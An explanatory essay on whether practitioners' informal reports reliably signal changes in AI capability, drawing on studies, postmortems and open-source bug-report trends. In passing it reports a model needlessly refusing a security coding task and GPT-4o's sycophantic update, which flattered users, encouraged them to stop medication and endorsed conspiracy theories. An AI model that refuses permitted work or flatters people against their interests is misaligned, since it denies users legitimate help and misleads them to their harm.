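# Practitioner reports as a signal of AI capability change

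## What practitioners report and what it could show

People who use AI systems at work often try new models on their own tasks and publish what happened. These practitioner reports describe what a system did, or failed to do, on a task the writer understands. Most rest on an informal occupational test, usually called "vibe-testing", in which someone tries a model on a task from their own job without a fixed protocol. Formal evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring rule. Practitioner reports are plentiful and easy to produce, and they cover work that no benchmark includes. It is much less clear whether anyone could combine them into a dependable signal that AI systems have become more capable, less capable or more hazardous. A signal here means a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but does not prove a cause.

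*Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) is a typical report. In January 2026 Moriarity, a software developer, tried to have Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model from the AI company Anthropic, prepare a small online business's accounts for its yearly tax return. The first attempt failed because Claude could not work out how to use the bookkeeping program Moriarity had written for it, and the program had faults of its own. For the next attempt Moriarity dropped the program, put the year's raw bank and payment files in a folder and wrote a short request. Claude asked for a few missing facts, such as the opening bank balance, and produced the year's statements in about six minutes. The closing cash balance, $2,728.70, matched the balances in the two accounts.

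This checked success shows that one model, in one set-up, could produce books with the right cash total, but it is poor evidence that AI had become better at bookkeeping. Moriarity's business took in only about $20,000 that year, and Moriarity calls the task relatively easy. Nobody ran an older model on the same files, and Moriarity suspects that some older models would have managed with a little coaxing. The check was also narrow, since an expense filed under the wrong heading would leave the cash total unchanged. Someone who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the same model failed.

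Reports from accountants have similar gaps. Damarapati (2026), in *AI Tool Review*, tried Claude on a sample of 273 invoices and 14 contracts. Claude flagged three variances between spending and contract terms, and Damarapati concluded that the capability "is already here". The report doesn't give the total number of variances in the sample, so a reader cannot tell what share Claude found. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), the head of a body that accredits financial modellers dates a step change to February 2026 and calls the earlier tools "lousy". This expert judgement covers a whole field of work, but the article includes no tasks that anyone could run again.

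### How people test models on their own work

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, April 2026), the most direct study of the practice, surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all were technical people, and 92% used AI daily. 82% had vibe-tested a model. Among their usual methods, 73% named trying tasks from their own workflow and 65% named comparing the outputs of different models, but only 39% named rerunning the same prompt to see whether the answer held. Just 10% kept a consistent set of test prompts, and about half improvised each time. About 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores indicated.

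The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose these for concreteness and variety, so the collection shows how people compare models but not how often they reach a given verdict. From both sources, they concluded that vibe-testers personalise what they ask and how they judge the answer. One tester pastes in a broken codebase and wants a terse fix, while another asks for a beginner's explanation and marks the model down for jargon.

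Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether this personalising changes which model wins. They invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and took 100 short programming problems from each of two benchmarks. One language model rewrote each problem as each user might put it. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems neutrally, without adding anything about the user. Other language models then judged pairs of answers from the user's point of view. An answer that passed the benchmark's tests beat one that failed; otherwise the judges weighed qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's workflow. The table gives the share of comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won on the first benchmark against the older GPT-4o and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B.

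| Invented user | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: neutral rewording | GPT-4o: personalised | GPT-OSS-20B: original | GPT-OSS-20B: neutral rewording | GPT-OSS-20B: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 19% | 77% | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% | 91% | 93% | 58% |

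The ranking flipped for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while neutral rewording barely changed it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from roughly tying with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B to winning at least 90% of comparisons for three of the four users. Results for two Qwen models of different sizes changed much less.

These flips mostly reflect which answer suited the user, and only slightly which model could do the job. When the researchers counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, about 93% of the original GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o comparisons became ties, and personalising the prompts raised GPT-5.1's share for the beginner only from 2% to 15%. The size of the effect also depends on which models write the prompts and judge the answers. When a different model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was removed from the judges, the beginner's preference for GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B rose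 from 4% to 40%, a large shift but not a reversal. Six graduate students supported the automated judges' results on the original prompts. On the personalised ones, the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time, over a handful of items, and Itzhak and colleagues treat that part as inconclusive. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that two careful people could test the same pair of models in the same week and publish opposite rankings.

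### Four explanations of a perceived change

If a tester finds that this month's system can do something last month's could not, the model may have changed. The harness, which is the software around the model, may also have changed, including its instructions, tools, memory handling or default settings. Or the tester may have learned to write better prompts, picked an easier task or had a lucky run. Of these, only a change in the model counts as a capability change in the strict sense, which is a change in what the model can do under stated conditions.

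To isolate the effect of the model, a tester has to keep everything else the same. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) came close in *Agents on Rails*, where they ran successive Claude models through one harness on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. The improvement may not be in programming ability. Kryukov and Petrov think the newer model is less likely to wrongly treat a security task as a security problem, which would mean the gain came from fewer needless refusals.

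Model and harness often change on the same day. Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over the code of LLVM, a widely used compiler project, and found hundreds of plausible bugs. The day after the write-up appeared, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.8, and a new mode for its coding tool. Lebar's first trials suggested that together they cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with very large error bars. Those trials can't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the new mode. Product changes can also make answers worse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards secretly weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company dropped the secrecy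 a day later.

Changes in the user are harder to spot, because the person writing the report is the one who changed. Moriarity succeeded on the second attempt partly by no longer over-directing the model. One remedy is to save old tasks and rerun them unaltered. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang (2025) urged programmers to build such a set from problems they had already given a model, and argued that this takes little extra effort. The survey's 10% figure suggests that few testers have done so.

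Chance matters more than most posts allow for, because a model can answer the same request differently on different attempts. If a model completes a task six times in ten and a new release is exactly as good, a person who tries each version once has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) of seeing the old one fail and the new one succeed. Nearly a quarter of such testers could honestly report an improvement that did not happen, and as many could report a decline. Repeating the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of tasks in Kryukov and Petrov's preliminary runs and 58 of 63, or 92%, in the official one, where they thought it "got unlucky". At that success rate, 63 independent runs have a standard error of about three and a half percentage points, so Fable 5.1's lead of a single run over Fable 5 is too small to show which model is more accurate.

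### The reporting chain

One report may reflect any of these causes. A count of many reports brings in further ones, because an event has to pass through several steps before anyone reads about it:

expected reports = users × tries per user × chance of the event per try × chance that someone notices it × chance that they report it + mistaken reports

In symbols, E[R] = N × t × p × d × r + m. The event may be a success on a task that used to fail, a botched answer or a harmful action. Mistaken reports, m, describe events that didn't happen, such as when a user blames the model for an error in their own data. The formula uses averages, so it suits a group of similar users. If heavy users both try more and notice more, an analyst should calculate each group separately and add the results.

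Suppose 100,000 people each try a system 20 times a week, the event happens once in 1,000 tries, users notice 30% of events, and they report 1% of those they notice. If there are also two mistaken reports a week, the expected total is eight, six of them genuine. If the event becomes twice as common and mistaken reports stay at two, the total rises to 14. With the event as rare as before, the total would also rise to 14 if the number of users doubled or a news story made people twice as willing to report it. The total can also stay at eight while the system improves, if the event becomes half as common and the number of users doubles.

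The question is therefore which of these factors changed. A new model or a new harness mainly changes p. New users and new tasks can change every factor. The actual count also varies by chance around the expected number, even when the expected number stays the same.

### Gains, losses and hazards

Practitioners can report a gain in ability only if they try a task that used to fail, and many stop trying. On the blog of the software vendor Everest Systems, one user recalls finding that Microsoft's Copilot could not manage basic sums in Excel and says, "I didn't try again." That user would not have reported any later improvement in Copilot's arithmetic. Keen testers have the opposite problem. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on a personal blog, found that the challenge with Fable 5 was thinking of tasks it could not do. Reports of gains are therefore likely to cluster around releases,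 when enthusiasts try the hard tasks they have saved. The publication Every, which runs a regular "vibe check", reported that Fable 5.1 solved coding challenges that its predecessor could not. A single success of this kind is good evidence if someone has checked it and the answer was not already in the model's training data.

People can notice a loss of quality without looking for it, because it affects tasks they do every day. Complaints can start without any announcement of a change, as they did earlier in 2026 after unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But one bad answer is weak evidence of a decline, because the old version sometimes gave bad answers too. Better evidence would be a change in the rate of bad answers, which few users track. Users may also miss a loss that affects only a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic estimated that the covert limits on Fable 5 would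 affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Goldman, the outcry began with a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, so critics had read about the limits and did not need to detect them.

The chain is least reliable for hazards. If the event in the example above happened once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand, the same 100,000 users would send a genuine report about once every three years, while mistaken reports would still arrive at two a week. Harm is also harder to notice because it may appear long after the conversation that led to it, and a person who wanted dangerous help and got it has no reason to tell anyone. Because of this under-reporting, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, and one well-documented case can justify an investigation even when there are far too few reports to show a trend.

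### What "reliable" would mean

A reliable system of reports would raise few false alarms, miss few real changes and give warning earlier than other methods do. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real changes. In the example with eight expected reports a week, if reports arrive independently, an analyst who raises an alarm at 14 or more will do so by chance in about 3% of weeks, or nearly twice a year. Watching 50 kinds of event would bring between one and two false alarms every week. With the same threshold of 14, the analyst has only about a 54% chance of detecting a true doubling of the event in its first week. Raising the threshold to 18 cuts false alarms to roughly one in twelve years for each kind of event, but lowers the chance of detecting the doubling in its first week to 17%. Real posts are not independent, because people read and repeat one another, so actual counts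 would vary more than this.

Waiting for more weeks of data improves both figures but reduces the third advantage, earliness. Reports are early only relative to another source, such as a benchmark run on release day or the developer's own internal monitoring. Reports that take a month to confirm what a test showed in an afternoon may be accurate, but they give no warning. The right balance also depends on what the alarm is for. If it concerns a possible hazard and takes an engineer a day to check, many false alarms for each true one are acceptable. Far fewer are acceptable if readers will take the alarm as news that a model has become better or worse at their work.

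## The case that practitioners notice what tests miss

A test contains only what its author thought to include. People at work also use AI in situations the author may not have considered, with half-finished projects, unusual files or a conversation left open overnight. The best argument for collecting their reports starts from this difference, and two groups of researchers have made it at length. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who deals with an AI system should be able to report a problem with it, and that an organisation should combine the reports to judge the whole system. They first posted the proposal in 2025, and their version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. In *Known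 Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adverse event reporting, in which a public body collects reports of harmful or unwanted events, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft.

### Conditions that no tester thought of

Gailmard and colleagues separate two kinds of ignorance about a new model. A known unknown is a question that someone can ask in advance, such as how the model will behave in a hospital. An unknown unknown is something nobody has thought to ask about, such as an unexpected ability or an unforeseen use. Developers can reduce known unknowns with more testing, but they can't write a test for a condition they haven't imagined. Other companies that adapt a general model for their own products may also unintentionally weaken its safety features or performance after the original developer has finished testing.

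Users also have an advantage in numbers. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who runs 2,000 realistic conversations has about an 18% chance of meeting it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each had one conversation a week, they would meet the fault about 50,000 times. A developer with enough money can close some of this gap by running more tests, but repeating tests won't reveal a fault that appears only under a condition they leave out.

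Practitioners also know what a right answer looks like in their own field. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments from doctors in a large American hospital system who used an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes. The doctors left 467 comments over 16 months and 50,123 appointments. Of the 390 comments related to safety, the largest group, 72, concerned medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and, in one example, too little detail on how a patient should taper off a drug. A tester without medical training could easily miss these errors.

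The same study shows how much a few people can shape what a set of reports appears to be about. The second-largest group of comments concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come from one specialist who commented often. One doctor sent 151 of the 467 comments, while 415 of the 470 doctors sent none. Dai, Huang and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist and do not estimate how common those problems are. That is enough for the argument about unknown unknowns, which only requires reports to reveal that a kind of fault exists.

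### From anecdotes to grounds for action

A single good report can reveal a fault, but Dai and colleagues argue for combining reports because many faults are invisible in a single case. Someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm cannot tell from the refusal whether the algorithm is unfair. If financially healthy Black applicants report refusals at a higher rate than similar applicants, there is something to investigate. One bad experience may be a fluke or a misunderstanding, and a growing number of similar ones is harder for a company to dismiss.

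Dai and colleagues compare how several existing collections of reports have been used. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the banks concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same database. Health officials, by contrast, search vaccine reports for events that occur unusually often, and have found side effects that way. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla foundation had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded which YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and people outside the English-speaking world fared worst. A project called FairFare pooled drivers' records to estimate what ride-hailing companies paid, and its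 figures influenced legislation.

These comparisons support aggregation less firmly than they seem to. Mozilla and FairFare each chose in advance what to measure, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that users discover unforeseen AI faults comes mostly from individual posts that nobody aggregated. No public system for AI in mainstream use yet both aggregates reports and reveals unforeseen faults, so the claim that one system can do both rests on analogy with other fields.

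Gailmard and colleagues are more concerned with what governments don't know. Developers hold most of the facts about their models, and regulators have few staff to find them. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget was $10 million, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. A company that assesses its own risks can choose what to emphasise, whereas a report follows from something that has already happened. Gailmard and colleagues also hope reports will show that some feared harms are rarer than expected, but that is harder to justify because they warn that voluntary systems miss many events.

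### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The example that supporters and AI companies discuss most began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Complaints spread on social media. Dai and colleagues write that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and agreed with conspiracy theories, and that some users noticed worse answers on quantitative tasks. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

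OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before launching the update. Its standard tests had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Experienced staff had tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the people in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such misgivings block a launch even when test results look good.

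User feedback had also helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The A/B test relied partly on the same buttons, but a thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer. The people who complained after the launch described what the model had done and why it was bad, as practitioner reports do.

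The episode is good evidence that hands-on use can reveal a fault that formal tests miss, but weaker evidence that such impressions are dependable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often the same testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. It is unclear how much the public complaints hastened the rollback, because OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend. Dai and colleagues call the users' feedback essential, while OpenAI mentions it as one of several sources.

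Dai and colleagues caution against generalising too far from the case, because the fault was unusually easy to make viral. It affected nearly everyone, anyone could produce an example in a minute, and many of the examples were funny or outrageous. Likes and reposts on X aggregated the reports by bringing the same complaint to the top of users' feeds. In the same months, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National publications covered these accounts, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues accept that this problem was harder to fix, since restoring an older model wouldn't have solved it. They suspect that the form of the evidence mattered too, because a long personal story doesn't look like a fault in a system.

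Some slow changes do show up in public posts if someone looks for them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Posts about therapy and personal attachment had appeared as early as March 2023, but their share began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Dai and colleagues say an analyst could have spotted the rise almost as it happened. A year later, after the rollback, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The forum data cannot show what caused the rise or how many users it involved, and they concern what people did with the model more than what it could do. Still, OpenAI might have learned about this use months earlier from public posts.

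### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code are a harder test of the argument, because Anthropic could not at first reproduce what users described. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| What Anthropic changed | Released | Undone | Days in effect | What its checks had found beforehand |
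|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Nothing wrong |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No loss of quality |

The first change lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and announced this in a message inside the tool. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people didn't change it, and after more complaints the company restored the higher default.

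The second change was meant to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can use its reasons for each edit in later work. Anthropic intended to clear the older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests, and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

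Anthropic describes a session left idle for an hour as a corner case. Willison had 11 such sessions open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in recently started ones. This is a good example of the argument about unforeseen conditions, since one of the tool's heavy users routinely worked in a way that the developer's engineers regarded as an exception.

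The last change came with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

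Only one of the three problems, the bug in idle sessions, is a clear case of users noticing something that tests had missed, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Anthropic's tests and internal use caught none of them. Anthropic's tests did detect that lower effort made results worse, but the company thought the trade-off worthwhile and its customers disagreed. A test also exposed the harm from the length limit. If the 3% fall was three percentage points from a success rate of 60%, a user would need about 4,200 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it by counting successes, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Users' complaints did, however, start the investigation that led to the wider tests.

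Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its findings about seven weeks later, on 23 April. Anthropic said the complaints were at first hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A simple count of complaints would also have mixed together three faults with different causes.

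Detailed reports were more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive for two weeks even with effort set to the maximum, so the lower default could not explain his complaint. The bug in idle sessions might have, and the dates roughly fit, but public discussion still centred on the effort setting when the article appeared on 14 April. Anthropic credits its eventual success to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

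Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 actions, according to InfoQ. Laurenzo found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading widely before it changed any code to editing almost at once, and needed correcting more often. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, which made it look as if the model was reasoning less. Laurenzo also dated the start of the decline to before the first of the three changes. Laurenzo was right that something had gone wrong, and the symptoms match the postmortem well, but even with that much data, Laurenzo could not establish the cause from outside.

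Users were right that quality had dropped, although the models had not changed. Anthropic found no fault in its API, through which other companies' software uses the same models, and Willison also concluded that the fault lay in the harness. Laurenzo's claim that "Claude has regressed" was true of the product, but anyone who recorded it as a capability change would have recorded a decline in Opus 4.6 that never happened. By contrast, OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o itself, but users exposed a change in the model's manner and safety, and OpenAI identified no lost ability in its account.

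### Reports of gains: curl and the Linux kernel

Many users would miss an improvement in AI because they have given up on using it for a task, but maintainers of open-source software see its output without choosing to test it. Strangers send them reports of suspected vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), and the maintainers have to check each one. Since 2025 many of the senders have used AI, so maintainers have continuously seen its output on real code.

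Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed in phones, cars and servers worldwide. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (July 2025) complained that about a fifth of the year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", confident reports of flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of all the reports had identified a real vulnerability, well below the share in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

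Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that by mid-2026 the slop had practically gone and the problem was now a flood of good reports. On 11 August 2025, a Google team sent curl the first accurate report that appeared to have come from AI. That September, a researcher using an AI code analyser sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. Poor reports kept arriving, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities, hoping to reduce them. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covered a talk Stenberg gave that day and described curl's experience with AI reports as mixed. Stenberg dates the general improvement to March. By late April, 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI reports became common. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of reports in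 the earlier part of the year identified a real fault that posed no security risk.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, described the same change that March. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he told a journalist, in remarks Willison reposted. He said the reports were now good and real. Another kernel maintainer, Willy Tarreau, wrote that the project's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* that most were sound, but many were duplicates from people with similar tools. When Stenberg asked on social media, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and Python, confirmed the trend. Stenberg calls the poll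 unscientific, and people who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer.

These remarks came after public tests and demonstrations had shown what AI could do. In August 2025, seven months before the turn at curl, teams at the DEF CON security conference competed with AI tools to find and repair flaws planted in curl and other programs. Google's accurate report arrived the same month. Specialists could therefore find real flaws with AI while most reports reaching the maintainers were still worthless. Anthropic did not announce Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release, until April 2026, some weeks after the turn that Kroah-Hartman described. In March, the maintainers reported something the competition could not have shown, that ordinary senders had also begun to submit accurate reports, on a scale that strained the people who had to respond.

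Their evidence does not settle why it happened. "Nobody seems to know why," Kroah-Hartman said, according to a second-hand account in AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026). Either many tools had become much better, or more people had started looking. In curl's case, ending the rewards also removed a motive for sending junk. That could raise the share of valid reports without any improvement in AI, but it could not raise the number of valid reports. In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week and 5% were valid, which is one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026, when Willison noted Stenberg's figure of more than one report a day, a 15% share meant about one real vulnerability a week.

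This tenfold rise could still come from more people using the same tools. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reported that Stenberg thinks better tooling was the main cause, and one observation in Stenberg's later posts supports that. Some senders still leave everything to the AI, including the explanation, and submit hundreds of rambling lines. In 2025 such reports tended to describe invented flaws, but now they are usually accurate. However, senders rarely name the model they used, so nobody can tie the change to a particular release or separate the effect of better models from that of better harnesses.

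A practitioner's report can also understate a new model's ability when earlier tools have already found the easier flaws. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and passed on the results. The analysis listed about 20 ordinary bugs and five confirmed vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the same code, removing the easier flaws, so even a stronger model could find fewer than its predecessors. Stenberg acknowledges that curl had become harder to fault and that Mythos may do better on other code.

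### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Choosing only the episodes in which practitioners were right makes them look perceptive. In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", giving outlines where it used to give finished work and telling them to complete the code themselves. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any such change. In January 2024, it released a new version that it said would reduce the laziness, but it did not explain the cause. The fix suggests that the behaviour was real, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour had become more common that autumn or users had started noticing and discussing something GPT-4 had always done.

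A later wave of complaints concerned a model that had certainly changed. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and announced early the next year that it would also withdraw GPT-4o from outside developers. Users protesting under the slogan #keep4o called its successors "cold" and "soulless", and the pressure led OpenAI to restore the old model for paying customers for a time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared successive GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. It found no earlier published study that had measured the users' claims, and it interpreted the protest as grief at losing a companion rather than a considered judgement that the newer models could do less. Even a large number of sincere users who correctly notice that a model has changed can be wrong about how it changed.

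Even the Claude Code episode, the best of the successes, included unconfirmed claims. Anthropic denied allegations from some users and competitors that it was deliberately weakening its models because it was short of computing power. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code was handing work to a cheaper model more often than users expected, which the postmortem does not address. One person who complained said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone watching the screen but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several steps later. If so, practitioners will notice less as they hand over more of their work to agents.

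Supporters of reporting can fairly reply that the only harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary investigation. Dai and colleagues list further inquiry among the actions that a pattern of reports might trigger, and they acknowledge that biased or malicious reports could make a system unusable. Whether the investigations are worthwhile depends on how many waves of complaints reveal no fault, and neither they nor Gailmard and colleagues have a count. Companies publish postmortems when they find a fault but have little reason to publish one when they don't. This is a practical problem for anyone reading complaints as they arrive. In early March 2026, Anthropic's staff were looking at reports that later proved to be right but could not yet distinguish them from the usual complaints.

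## The case for measurement in place of reports

If a company's own engineers can't tell a true complaint from the usual ones when it arrives, it may be better to measure the system directly and pay less attention to complaints. Sceptics of practitioner reports favour measurement because, they argue, people misjudge what AI does for them, even just after using it. They also point out that developers and outside researchers now have tools that can detect a change in a model without relying on anyone's opinion.

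### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known evidence of misjudgement comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed, and logged their own time. Most also recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5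 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Becker and colleagues had also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result. On average, the economics experts predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%.

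This finding is out of date as evidence about AI, because the models are several generations old. The programmers also worked on large, mature projects they already knew extremely well, which left AI less room to help. More recent results differ. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment with design software, people who used AI saved 20% of their time overall, although product designers alone showed no significant saving.

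The trial is still relevant as a finding about self-judgement. The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, and the measured slowdown rests on times that they logged themselves. But they misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it. They had never seen that comparison, because nobody did the same task both ways, and a better model doesn't make it any easier to see.

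People make the same mistake on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or correcting a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and other people did them. The predictions for unaided work were about right, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. For work with AI, the prediction was 43 seconds and the actual time was 86. People expected AI to save almost a minute, but it saved 7.5 seconds, and on the easier tasks it added ten seconds.

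People told to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and they believed more strongly that it was faster. In a companion experiment reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that using AI took about as long as working alone but felt less demanding, so people may mistake ease for speed.

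These results give strong reason to doubt practitioner reports that depend on a comparison with work the writer didn't do, such as "this month's model saves me an hour a day", or on a memory, such as "it's worse than last month". They give hardly any reason to doubt a report that a macro deleted the wrong rows, or that a closing balance matched the bank's, because such reports depend on neither. None of the experiments tested whether people can recognise a wrong answer in their own field.

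### A second trial and a survey

METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025, and the outcome shows that direct measurement can fail too. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom were in the original trial. Those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the other 47 took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

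METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

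The missing people and tasks could change the estimate considerably. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and arrives at about 20% on assumptions that deliberately favour a high figure. METR thinks that programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It relies on conversations with participants for at least the direction of this change, even though it had earlier shown that such impressions can be badly misleading.

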